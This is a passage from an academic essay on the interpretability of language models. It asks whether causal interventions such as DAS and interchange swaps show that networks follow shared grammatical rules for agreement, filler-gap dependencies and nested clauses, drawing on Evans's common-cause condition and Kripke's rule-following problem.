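- *Judgement*: "Is 'The keys is lost' correct English?", where it should answer *no*.

The experimenter would first use DAS on the prediction task alone to find a *subspace* (a small set of directions in the hidden state) that encodes the subject's grammatical number. She would then keep the alignment map fixed and swap the values in that subspace in the other tasks. The table shows what should happen if all three tasks use the same representation of number.

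| Task | Base | Source | Word where we swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The keys | The key | *keys* | *are* | *is* |
| Inference | The sheep are in the barn | The sheep is in the barn | *are* | *several* | *one* |
| Judgement | The keys is lost | The key is lost | *keys* | *no* | *yes* |

The experimenter should train the map on one task only. If she trained a new map for each task, DAS could find a different subspace each time, and the results would show only that the subject's number is encoded somewhere in the hidden state. She would also have to leave out any prompts that the model answers wrongly before the swap, since a model may be good at agreement but bad at answering questions about it.

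Finding a shared subspace would show that the three tasks use the same representation of number, but it would still fall short of level 1.5. The network could still have three separate rules, one from the number of a subject to a verb, one from a verb to the number of a subject, and one from both to a verdict. Peacocke is interested in the information in the connections between the subject's number and the verb's, so the experimenter has to change those connections.

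She could do so by training the model further, only on prediction and with agreement reversed, until it writes *is* after plural subjects and *are* after singular ones. If a single state holds the information for all three tasks, the change should spread to the other two. The model should accept "The keys is lost" and take "The sheep are in the barn" to be about one sheep. If the tasks have separate rules, it should keep rejecting the first sentence and keep answering *several* to the second.

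This version could also mislead, because the model might learn only that *is* and *are* have changed places. Results on all three tasks would then change even though no agreement rule had. Testing other verbs would expose this. If the retrained model also accepts "The keys has disappeared" and rejects "The keys have disappeared", the change has affected more than those two words.

In a model that reads from left to right, the tasks differ in more than direction, because inference and judgement require the model to answer a question. BERT would allow a cleaner comparison because it was trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. An experimenter can have it predict the verb in "The keys ___ lost" and the noun in "The ___ are lost". These two tasks have the same format and differ only in the direction of the dependence.

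The earlier agreement experiments bear on only part of this. When Arora and colleagues swapped the number of a subject in Pythia models, they measured the effect on the next word, which is the prediction task. The closest parallel for the edit is Meng and colleagues' experiment, which made a model place the Eiffel Tower in another city. Their edit influenced both direct answers and free writing, as we would expect if both drew on the same information. But that information was a fact about a landmark, and the model could use it in the same direction both times, from the tower to its surroundings.

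If the edit to agreement changed the model's predictions but not its judgements, that would not refute Peacocke's criterion, which applies to one mechanism at a time. The mechanisms for predicting verbs and judging sentences might each draw on their own copy of the information that subjects and verbs share number. Evans's condition would then hold twice, with one common cause for the predictions and another for the judgements. But the result would refute the idea that a single body of knowledge underlies speaking, understanding and judging. Linguists usually assume this when they write one grammar for a speaker, but it is a further claim that neither a competence grammar nor a successful test on one task supports.

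## Transfer across constructions and languages as evidence of a common cause

Rules of grammar cover different kinds of sentences as well as different tasks. In the question "Who did the man like?" and the cleft "It was the boy that the man liked", listeners interpret a phrase near the front as the object of a verb that has no object after it. Linguists call the phrase a *filler* and the empty place after the verb a *gap*, and many of them think one rule for *filler–gap dependencies* covers questions, clefts, relative clauses and other constructions. If a single state explains how a network handles all of these, as Evans's condition requires, a direction in the hidden state that records a filler in questions should also record it in clefts. The experimenter can find the direction using questions alone, then swap values along the same direction in clefts.

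An arbitrary map is unlikely to pass such a *transfer* test, because it has no entries for sentences that were not used to build it. Parasite features can pass a test with new words, but a new construction is a harder test because it changes how the sentence marks the filler.

### Seven English constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, ran this test on three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. They wrote pairs of sentence beginnings that differ only in whether they contain a filler. The verb still needs an object unless there is a filler, in which case the sentence can end or move on after the verb. The table gives an example of each construction and how many times that construction occurred in 16,622 English sentences from the web.

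| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Next word | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question (*know*) | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | full stop / *him* | 308 for both kinds |
| Embedded question (*wonder*) | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | full stop / *him* | |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | question mark / *him* | 82 |
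| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | *was* / *him* | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | full stop / *the boy* | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | *was* / *it* | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | full stop / *the boy* | 6 |

They trained DAS on 200 sentences and their partners to find one direction for each layer and each word from the filler to the verb. The score is how far a swap moves the log-odds from the base's next word towards the source's, measured in the layer where the swap works best and averaged over 400 test sentences. In one version, they trained on six constructions and tested on the seventh. They also varied *animacy*, which is whether the filler refers to a person (*who*, with *him* as the alternative next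 word) or a thing (*what*, with *it*).

The next table gives the average scores implied by the coefficients of their regression for the 1.4-billion-weight model.

| Word where they swapped | Construction in training, same animacy | Construction in training, other animacy | New construction, same animacy | New construction, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.16 | 1.98 | 0.54 |
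| *the* | 3.97 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Noun | 2.99 | 1.59 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 7.09 | 10.83 | 6.77 |

At the verb, a direction tested on a construction it wasn't trained on scores 94% as high as on its training constructions, and the difference is not statistically significant. Changing animacy within the same constructions lowers the score much more, by about 39%. At the filler, a new construction alone halves the score. So the network's signal at the verb is almost the same for all seven constructions, but it depends heavily on whether the missing object is a person, a distinction that is not part of any standard rule for filler–gap dependencies.

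Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald also trained directions on one construction at a time, to find out which constructions are *sources*, whose directions work well on other constructions, and which are *sinks*, on which other constructions' directions work well. Rarer constructions tended to be sinks, and frequent ones tended weakly to be sources. They suggest that the network learns robust mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuses them for rare ones. Relative clauses, the most frequent construction, were nevertheless a poor source, and topicalization, one of the rarest, was a poor sink. They attribute these exceptions to similarity, since transfer was better between constructions that share the type of filler (a *wh*-word or a phrase), the word order, or the kind of phrase that contains the clause.

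Whether a construction looks like a "source" or a "sink" depends on what we divide the scores by. Suppose questions and pseudo-clefts use exactly the same direction, but sentences with and without a filler lie 4 units apart along it in questions and 8 units apart in pseudo-clefts. If each unit moves the log-odds by 1, the direction scores 4 on questions and 8 on pseudo-clefts, whichever construction we trained it on. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald divided each score by the score on the training construction, which gives 200% from questions to pseudo-clefts and 50% the other way. Pseudo-clefts then look like a sink, although the two constructions rely equally on the same state. Dividing by the score of a direction trained on the tested construction gives 100% both ways.

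*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) reports the scores needed for this comparison. The model has the same design as GPT-2 Small, and its training text of about 100 million words approximates what an English-speaking child hears by age twelve.

| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

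A direction trained on topicalization was 74% as effective on questions as one trained on questions, while transfer from questions to topicalization was 63% by the same measure. Desai and Nair had expected more transfer from questions, since questions are far more frequent, and the difference disappeared in versions of the model trained on more text. They conclude that the model learned representations specific to items and constructions. But most of the effect transferred, so a shared state with additions for each construction fits the scores at least as well.

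Transfer was weaker when the sentence had an extra clause. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald took directions trained on sentences like "I know who the man liked" and applied them to "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked on the opening words, which is unsurprising because a model reading from left to right can't yet tell the two sentences apart. The effect dropped at *said* and recovered gradually up to *liked*.

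### Transfer without a shared rule

Two constructions can share a direction for reasons unrelated to a rule, most obviously because they share *output words*. Four of the seven constructions have a full stop as the next word after a gap, so a direction that makes full stops more likely would help with all four. Transfer to relative clauses, where the next word is *was*, is better evidence for a rule. But most of the alternatives are still pronouns, so a direction that makes pronouns less likely would work nearly everywhere.

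Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald therefore included a control with the same next words and no filler. "Last night some man ran" can end there, whereas "Yesterday that boy liked" needs an object such as *him*. The filler–gap directions had much less effect on these sentences, and on subject–verb agreement, a second control. But the first control is weaker than it looks, because *last night*, *yesterday*, *some man* and *that boy* don't indicate whether an object will follow, so a swap at these words could not change the answer whatever direction we used. At the verb, a swap moves the hidden state only as far as *ran* and *liked* differ along the direction. If that difference is small, the score is low even for a direction that strongly favours full stops. A stricter control would add the shift from a pair of questions to "Yesterday that boy liked" and test whether the full stop becomes more likely.

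Animacy can make transfer look narrower or broader than it is. If all the sentences involve people, a direction for "the missing object is *him*" will transfer among constructions, and we might mistake it for a direction for gaps in general. Training on *who* and testing on *what* separates the two. The drop from 10.83 to 6.77 at the verb suggests that the direction mixes both kinds of information. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, point out that even this test keeps some of the output words, such as the full stop, so the distribution is not fully new. Their own sentences have several possible output words for most constructions and a separate test vocabulary. The DAS results on this vocabulary fluctuated a good deal, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

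The hardest case for inferring a common cause from transfer is a late direction that only steers the choice of verb or punctuation. Every construction must end in a choice of next word, so all of them may pass through one such direction just before the output, even if the earlier processing differs. We would then expect high transfer at the verb, which is where the scores are highest. Interchange interventions give some protection against this, because the swapped value comes from a source in the tested construction. The direction must therefore also separate clefts with a filler from clefts without one. If it only steered, it would have the same value in both, and the swap would do nothing. A parasite feature, which combines a steering direction with a discriminative one, can still pass this test, and it would transfer wherever its discriminative direction still works. If that direction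 responds to *wh*-words, it should fail on clefts and topicalization, whose fillers are phrases like *the boy*. Transfer from questions to those two constructions is therefore more informative than transfer between two types of question.

Another safeguard is to train a second direction on the same sentences with the answers reversed and subtract its score from the original direction's. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) does this for its filler–gap experiments. The remaining effect depends on the real pairing of sentences and answers, but the subtraction would not remove the effect of a parasite that implements that pairing.

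### Which parts of the network do the work

Even a real shared direction at the verb doesn't show how the network computes it. A language model could have seven separate detectors for fillers that all write to one direction, much as the hybrid network had 100 units for sentences feeding 20 units for words. Millière and Buckner cite the filler–gap experiments as having identified a circuit, but the experiments found directions, and several circuits could produce the same direction.

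Kumon and Yanaka swapped the outputs of individual attention heads and of the modules that process each word separately. This needs no training, so there is no search that could overfit. In Pythia 1B, the same three middle-layer heads (two in layer 7 and one in layer 9) carried the information to the verb in the filler–gap constructions. The pattern was different in a control task that required the model to know which country Paris or Rome is the capital of. They found a similarly shared and localised mechanism in larger Pythia models and in two Gemma models, and strengthening the heads improved the models' accuracy on a benchmark of acceptability judgements.

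Kumon and Yanaka made these swaps within each construction and compared the resulting patterns. Two constructions that use the same heads could still send different signals through them. The transfer experiments show that the signals are alike at the verb, and Kumon and Yanaka's results show that the same parts of the network carry them there. Together, these findings support a common cause that starts earlier than the verb, but neither shows that the network has a single way of recognising fillers.

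Evidence from learning is less favourable to a common cause. Evans would expect a learner with one state for all the constructions to get better at them together. Kumon and Yanaka examined Pythia 1B at several points in its training and found that its scores on embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000, while its scores on the much rarer pseudo-clefts were still short of theirs at step 10,000. The network ended up using the same mechanism for both, but it seems to have extended that mechanism to pseudo-clefts later. Desai and Nair also describe an experiment in which Katherine Howitt and colleagues retrained recurrent networks on data with added examples of clefts or topicalization, and the networks got no better at the other constructions. Since training changes the weights, this experiment is closer to Davies's evidence from revision than any swap is, and it suggests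 that those networks had separate rules. It would have to be repeated on transformers to show whether the same is true of them.

### From one language to another

English and Italian both require a verb to agree with its subject, but *men* and *uomini* start with different letters and are followed by different verbs. If a direction trained on English also changes the verb in Italian, shared English words can't explain the transfer.

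In an early study from 2024, Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà compared the circuits for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish and found them consistent. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied 23 languages in two models: Llama-3-8B, whose training text is mostly English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed to be multilingual. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which express a hidden state as a sum of a few *features* chosen from a large set. For each language and grammatical concept, such as number or tense, they trained a probe on the middle layer and listed the 32 features that most influenced the probe.

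Up to half of a concept's features were the same across languages, whereas different concepts shared 13.9% of their features on average. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the probes on Llama fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

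The removal experiment shows which features the probes rely on, but the model may rely on others. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had less effect on what the model wrote. They therefore also forced single features to high or low values while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the intended property of the translation (tense, gender or number) and seldom changed the other two. But the forced values were usually outside the features' normal range, and the output was sometimes nonsense. The results are good evidence that the model records number in similar ways across languages, but not that one agreement rule connects subjects to verbs in all of them.

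Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested transfer across languages directly. They trained a single direction in one language and swapped values along it in others, across 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion weights. They tested three rules: number agreement between subject and verb, the choice between *he* and *she* after a name, and filler–gap dependencies in embedded questions. Not every language has all three rules. Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number. Seven European languages appeared in all three experiments.

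Directions trained in one language had a significantly larger effect in other languages than in the controls, for all three rules and all four models. One control used arbitrary next words, like Arora and colleagues' control with *dog* and *give*. Another applied a direction trained for one rule to sentences that test a different rule. Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar syntax, at each of the nine word positions analysed. The amount of text a model had been trained on in a language mattered less. Some languages were "hubs", with a lot of transfer both to and from other languages. These tended to be the languages most similar to the others in the sample, though these correlations rest on only 7 to 13 languages.

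Because the sentences in different languages were translations of one another, transfer could arise without a shared rule. The direction might separate *man* from *men*, and a multilingual model might give *uomo* and *uomini* hidden states similar to those of *man* and *men* simply because they are translations. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues raise this possibility and give two replies. The directions still worked with other grammatical next words, and the degree of transfer depended on syntactic similarity, which they would not expect if transfer came only from translation. The second reply is weak, because they also found that languages with similar syntax tend to share more cognates and tokens, so translations might be more alike in those languages too. A more direct test would apply the direction to Italian nouns whose translations never occurred in the English training set.

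Comparisons between languages can also mislead when a probe works better in some languages than in others. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained a probe for agreement errors in each of 17 languages, using the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B, and applied each probe to the other 16. Accuracy fell with syntactic distance, with a correlation of −0.66. But in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five most distant languages, the probe did no better than guessing even in its own language, and without these four the correlation weakened to −0.47. A failure to transfer from Turkish may therefore mean only that nobody has found the direction that encodes agreement errors in Turkish.

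Rahbar then added each language's probe direction to the hidden states of the other languages. This strengthened the preference for the grammatical sentence by 2.85 more than a random direction of the same size did, compared with 6.21 when a language received its own direction. The probe direction did better than the random one in 223 of the 272 ordered pairs of languages. The benefit seemed to shrink with distance between languages when the pairs were treated as independent (p = 0.0006), but not when the analysis treated the 17 languages as the independent units (p = 0.155). Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues partly guard against the error of treating pairs as independent, because their regression allows for differences between individual languages. Adding a direction is weaker evidence than a swap, since it can work with a direction that only steers the model's output.

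The table compares the kinds of experiment in this section.

| What the experimenters do | Studies | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a learned direction and swap along it in a new construction or language | Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald; Desai and Nair; Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues | The same direction separates the sentences and changes the output in both |
| Find the parts that matter in each case and compare them | Ferrando and Costa-jussà; Kumon and Yanaka | The same parts are at work, perhaps with different signals |
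| Remove features, or force them to a value | Brinkmann and colleagues | A probe relies on the same features in several languages, and they can change the output |
| Add a direction from another language | Rahbar | The direction can steer the output in both languages |

Similar hidden states are weaker evidence of a common cause than an intervention that transfers between languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language and found that a rotation could recover one model's hidden states from the other's, although two separate networks can't share a state. Swapping values along a fixed direction in one multilingual model is a stricter test, because it allows no rotation between languages. But it can't rule out that separate weights write English and Italian number to the same direction. One could test this by retraining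 the model to reverse agreement only in English and then checking whether Italian agreement also reverses.

If the Italian verbs changed too, the network's rule would be more general than any rule in a grammar of English, because sentences of both languages would share a cause. Transfer can therefore be evidence that a grammar is too narrow, as well as evidence that one is too broad. But it can't show everything about the wider rule. Arabic has a dual as well as a singular and a plural, and Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues note that a direction trained on English number would not reveal the dual even if the model handled all three by one mechanism.

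### Partial and failed transfer

Almost all the transfer in these experiments is partial. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald ask how systematic a network must be before its behaviour counts as rule-like, and add that human grammar may not have sharp boundaries either. Evans's condition gives a more definite answer, but to apply it the experimenter has to report more than an average.

A log-odds score can make transfer look partial even when the intervention changes the model's answer every time. The average of 6.77 at the verb, for a new construction and the other animacy, multiplies the odds in favour of the source's word by about 870. If the model had preferred the base's word by 5, a shift of either 6.77 or 11.55 would reverse its choice. If it had preferred the base's word by 8, only the larger shift would. The same log-odds score can therefore occur with an interchange-intervention accuracy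 of 0% or 100%, so it would be best to report both measures.

The average also does not show how the effect is distributed across constructions. Suppose that a direction keeps, on average, 60% of its effect outside the construction it came from. It might have 60% of the effect in every construction, with the rest coming from states specific to each. Evans's condition allows this, since it requires only that one state help to explain the responses to all the sentences a rule covers. Or the direction might have its full effect in three constructions out of five and none in the other two. The common cause would then cover only three constructions, and the rule as linguists state it would be too broad for this network. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald found that transfer was uneven, with directions trained on other constructions having noticeably less effect in embedded questions and relative clauses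 than in the rest.

Low transfer can also come from a second state that interferes with a shared one. English speakers accept "I know what he looked down and saw" but tend to reject "I know what he hates art and loves", although both have a gap after the last verb. Boguraev and Mahowald trained directions on plain embedded questions in three small models and applied them to 33 such coordinated phrases. The directions had more effect on phrases where the model expected a gap more strongly. They conclude that the models process these sentences with the ordinary filler–gap mechanism, which something blocks to varying degrees. To find what blocks it, they trained another direction to turn unacceptable phrases into acceptable ones, and it also worked on held-out phrases. On this account, the low scores reflect an additional rule, and the filler–gap rule also covers the blocked sentences.

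The network in Kumon and Yanaka's other experiment may use several narrower rules. English allows *any* and *ever* only in some contexts, including negation ("No student has ever..."), conditionals, questions, and phrases with *only* or a superlative. When Kumon and Yanaka swapped the outputs of heads and modules in eight such contexts, the important parts differed from one context to the next, unlike in the filler–gap constructions. In sentences with *no*, for example, the information reached the later words in earlier layers. The network may still have rules for *any*, one for negation, another for conditionals and so on, and each could meet Evans's condition for the sentences it covers. Linguists disagree about whether a single principle governs these contexts, so a network with several rules would not be obviously wrong about English.

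A less interesting explanation is that one rule operates in different layers in different contexts, and comparing which parts of the model matter can't exclude it. An experimenter could train a direction on sentences with *no*, test it in every layer on sentences with *if* and *only*, and repeat this from each context to all the others. Each group of contexts that transfer to each other would be a candidate for one rule. To avoid choosing groups to suit the scores, she would then have to predict the results for a context she had left out, such as *hardly* or *without*.

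## Which inputs to intervene on when a rule covers unboundedly many sentences

An experimenter can test whether a rule applies beyond the sentences used to find it by leaving out a context such as *hardly* and then predicting the results for that context. But a rule of grammar covers unboundedly many sentences, and she can test only finitely many, however many contexts she adds. The score therefore depends on which sentences she picks.

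### How the choice of pairs changes the score

IIA is an average, and Geiger and colleagues define it relative to a probability distribution over interventions. The theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate, as Pîslar and colleagues point out, so the experimenter has to choose.

Two algorithms always choose the right verb for the earlier prompts "Today the key", "Today the keys", "Yesterday the key" and "Yesterday the keys". One works out tense and number separately and then chooses the verb. The other has a single variable, the verb itself. Suppose a network's hidden state at a late layer records only the chosen verb, but an experimenter believes it records number and copies the whole state from source to base. The network then outputs the source's verb. The first algorithm predicts a verb with the source's number and the base's tense, so this prediction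 is wrong whenever the two prompts differ in tense.

Suppose her sample has 96 prompts with *today* and four with *yesterday*, and half of each kind are plural. These 100 prompts give 10,000 ordered pairs.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | IIA for tense and number | IIA for the verb alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 92% | 100% |
| Same tense | 9,232 | 100% | 100% |
| Different tense | 768 | 0% | 100% |

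The 92% score, compared with 50% for a swap that did nothing, comes entirely from pairs on which the two algorithms agree. If half the prompts were about yesterday, the same swap in the same network would score 50%.

Experimenters can test pairs on which rival algorithms disagree, though this works only for rivals that somebody has thought of. They can also report the largest error instead of the average, as Sander Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019. That would have exposed the problem here, but a single failed swap would then be enough to reject any algorithm proposed for a language model. Evans's condition suggests something in between. It requires a common cause for all the sentences a rule covers, including rare ones, so experimenters should score each kind of sentence separately and not weight the kinds by their frequency in text.

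*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, fixes the source for each base in advance because the source largely defines the task. This makes the methods comparable, but the fixed pairs may still fail to separate two algorithms. The choice of pairs may matter less when training a map than when scoring it. In an experiment on multiple-choice questions in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), how bases were paired with sources mattered little on its own, compared with which output the training pushed the altered network towards.

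### Values that real inputs produce

Sutter and colleagues call interchange interventions *input-restricted* because they copy their values from real inputs. The values can also come from another such intervention, so an experimenter may swap a subject's grammatical number in one run and use the result as the source for a second swap. Constructive abstraction also covers interventions that set values no input could produce.

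The case for wider interventions is that natural values may reveal too little. If the value along some direction is always 0 for singular subjects and 1 for plural subjects, swaps cannot show whether the later layers respond to the exact value or only to whether it exceeds a threshold. Setting the value to 0.3 or 0.7 would show this. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that go much further, multiplying a feature's value by up to 15.

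One objection to such values is that nobody knows what they mean. An alignment normally doesn't match them to anything in the algorithm, so if 1 means plural, the algorithm makes no prediction for 15. Extreme values can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues show this by taking the small network in which adding a difference of averages made a singular subject plural, and giving it a third possible output and a number that represents the context. When the difference is added, the network gives the expected output as long as the context number is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it gives the third output, which no context number in that range would naturally produce. An experimenter who tested only low context numbers would miss this, and Grant and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every context.

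Restricting the values does not remove the danger, because a swap can still combine natural values in unnatural ways. Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry most of the variation in the hidden state, and the direction that ordinary DAS had found, so that any success would probably have to come from other directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, without any planted pathways, about 30% of the successful agreement swaps at the last word then depended on later units being outside their normal range. In a milder version of this test on Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successful swaps did.

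Evans's condition concerns responses to sentences, so it remains better by default to restrict interventions to values that real inputs produce, though wider interventions can suggest how the later layers use a variable. But when a rule is unbounded, the values that real inputs produce include those from sentences longer than any the experimenter has tried.

### From 100 sentences to infinitely many

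Evans's language is finite, so someone could in principle memorise it. Suppose we add a prefix *N* that negates a sentence, so that *NFa* is true if and only if *Fa* is not, *NNFa* is true if and only if *NFa* is not, and so on. T2 would need one more axiom, but T1 would need infinitely many, which no finite speaker could store.

This seems to make Evans's case easier, but no speaker or network ever responds to infinitely many sentences. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so it has finitely many possible inputs. GPT-2 Small could not store a complete list of them, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and the model has only 124 million weights. A network could still have a separate mechanism for each number of *N*s up to some limit.

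The common-cause condition therefore needs to be extended. If one state carries the rule for *N*, it must help to explain the responses to both *NFa* and *NNFa*, and it must be used twice in the second case. A transformer can partly meet this requirement, because each layer applies the same weights at every word position and can process several *N*s at once. But a step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights. A network that removed one *N* per layer would have a separate state for each level, and a twelve-layer network could remove at most twelve *N*s.

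Nested clauses raise the same problem. In "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised was", each noun needs its own verb. A hidden state of 768 numbers cannot have a separate direction for every possible level of embedding. Attention can retrieve information from the nouns' positions, so the network need not store everything in one place, but it has a fixed number of layers for matching nouns to verbs. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that attention can handle nesting up to a bounded depth, given explicit assumptions about resources.

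### An unbounded algorithm as an abstraction

Causal abstraction can handle unbounded algorithms, as the bubble-sort example from Geiger and colleagues shows. The causal model they start from has infinitely many variables. There is one for each place in the list after each pass of exchanges, and there are others for the comparisons and for the item that a pass carries along. A short list fills the first few places, and the rest are marked "unused".

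| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Later places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 2 | 1 | Unused |
| After pass 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Unused |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Unused |
| After every later pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | Unused |

They abstract this model in three steps:

1. Drop the comparisons and the carried items, so that each row depends directly on the row above.
2. Merge all the rows below the input, place by place. The variable for place 1 now has an infinite sequence as its value, here 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The merged variables depend on one another in both directions, which makes the model cyclic.
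3. Replace each sequence with the value at which it settles, here 1, 2 and 3.

The result relates every finite list to its sorted version. A similar construction could relate a grammar to a processor that handles embedding one level at a time.

However, the model that Geiger and colleagues start from is unbounded, like the algorithm they derive. Suppose instead that a network with twelve layers performed one pass of bubble sort per layer. It would sort every list of up to 13 items, but a list of 14 items in reverse order needs 13 passes. An alignment need not translate every state, so we could still call bubble sort an abstraction of the network for lists of up to 13 items. But an algorithm that sorts those lists and does something else with longer ones would be an equally good abstraction.

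### Rules that deviate beyond the tested length

The philosopher Saul Kripke made a problem of this kind famous in 1982. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit the hypothesis that she means addition by "plus", but they fit equally well the hypothesis that she means *quus*, which gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The grammatical counterpart is a rule that makes a verb agree with its own subject in sentences with up to six levels of embedding and with the nearest noun in deeper ones. A network that follows this rule passes every test limited to six levels, with or without interventions.

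We can do more with a network than Kripke could with his speaker. Its weights determine its response to a sentence with seven levels, and we can run that sentence. If the network switched rules at seven levels, some part of it would have to detect the depth, and an experimenter might find and disable that part. Such a part can be hard to notice, since the pathways that Liu and Chen planted were inactive on every ordinary prompt in their benchmark. A network can also deviate from a rule without switching to another, as the sorting network does when it runs out of layers.

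Testing the network on more sentences shows what it does, but not whether a wrong verb at seven levels of embedding is a mistake in applying an unbounded rule or a correct application of a bounded one. Kripke raised the same problem for the view that a speaker's dispositions determine what she means, because a speaker's dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes.

### How models handle deeper embedding

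Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested transformers in 2022 on agreement in nested clauses. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), the models were nearly perfect when the embedded subject stood next to its verb but performed below chance in longer constructions, where people generally did better. In a later experiment, a large model outperformed people on almost all the nested structures after seeing two example sentences, and eight examples improved the results further. The earlier failure therefore does not necessarily show that models lack the rule.

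*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested language models' comprehension of sentences with one to six levels of embedding. Half of the 360 sentences were plausible, like "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and half had the same structure but described unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Three models without extended reasoning answered about 80% of the questions correctly at level 1 and between 24% and 52% at level 6. The table gives the accuracy of one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the easiest questions, such as "What did the cat do?". With "thinking" on, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

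| Levels of embedding | Plausible, no thinking | Implausible, no thinking | Plausible, thinking | Implausible, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

The choice of sentences matters here, as the choice of pairs did above. In a plausible sentence, a guess based on what cats and dogs usually do often agrees with the grammar, so a high score is weak evidence that the model tracked the structure. Implausible sentences help distinguish guessing from tracking the structure, and on these the accuracy of the model without thinking falls to 43%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these results are weak evidence about today's best systems. Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 volunteers, whose accuracy on plausible sentences was 83%, 67%,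 39% and 72% at levels 1 to 4. Only three people judged each sentence, so these figures are too noisy for a comparison.

The cause of a decline is easier to find in small networks trained from scratch. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025), transformers learned to evaluate nested logical expressions and were then tested on expressions up to ten levels deep, twice the maximum in training. Accuracy fell with depth, and the accuracies of four-layer and eight-layer networks never differed by more than 1%. If the networks had failed because they had too few layers, the eight-layer ones should have coped with deeper expressions. More likely, they had learned something specific to the depths they had seen. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports a similar failure in a small transformer, which handled nested parentheses well at shallow depths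 but not at deeper ones.

Embedding depth is easy to confuse with the distance between a subject and its verb, because in a sentence with several embedded clauses the innermost subject stands closest to its verb. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), probes for syntactic structure were more accurate at deeper levels, apparently because the distances were shorter. An experimenter therefore has to vary depth and distance separately, for example by inserting "near the old station" between the subject and its verb, which adds distance without adding a clause.

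These are behavioural and probing results, and the intervention evidence covers much less depth. In the filler–gap experiments, directions learned from simple sentences kept only part of their effect when Boguraev and colleagues added one clause. An experimenter could test greater depths by learning a direction for number from sentences with one level of embedding, then swapping along that same direction at two, three and more levels. After "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised", the verb should be *was*. Giving *report* a plural value should change it to *were*, and giving *journalist* a plural value should not. A network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would do the opposite. Reporting IIA for each depth would show how far a single state explains the network's verbs.

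### Idealisation, bounded rules and degrees

Suppose such an experiment succeeds up to four levels and then gradually fails. One reply is to idealise, as Chomsky does for speakers. People also lose track of deeply nested clauses. Linguists attribute this to limited memory and attention rather than to a grammar that stops at three levels, partly because people do better with time, pencil and paper.

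We can test this justification on a network. If limited resources hide a general rule, then relaxing the limit without changing the state that implements the rule should let the network succeed on more sentences. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit this prediction, since its accuracy on the implausible sentences at level 6 rose from 43% to 92% when it wrote out its reasoning. But it may have reasoned explicitly about clauses, as a student applies a textbook rule, and then the gain would not be evidence of tacit knowledge. An experimenter would have to show that the state that causes its choices at shallow depths also plays a causal role in the longer computation. The idealisation fits the small networks badly, because doubling their layers did not help. If we idealise without such evidence, we invite Kripke's objection, because we would be using the unbounded rule to decide which responses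 are mistakes when the question was whether the network follows that rule.

A second reply is that the network has a rule that covers only sentences up to four levels. This claim goes no further than the evidence and can still be substantial. A direction that transfers from the first level to the other three is evidence that the network has one state for all four levels rather than four separate states. However, Madhusudan and colleagues found a steady decline rather than a sudden collapse, so the choice of four over three or five may be arbitrary. The network also need not contain anything that corresponds to the number four, just as no part of the sorting network represents the number 13.

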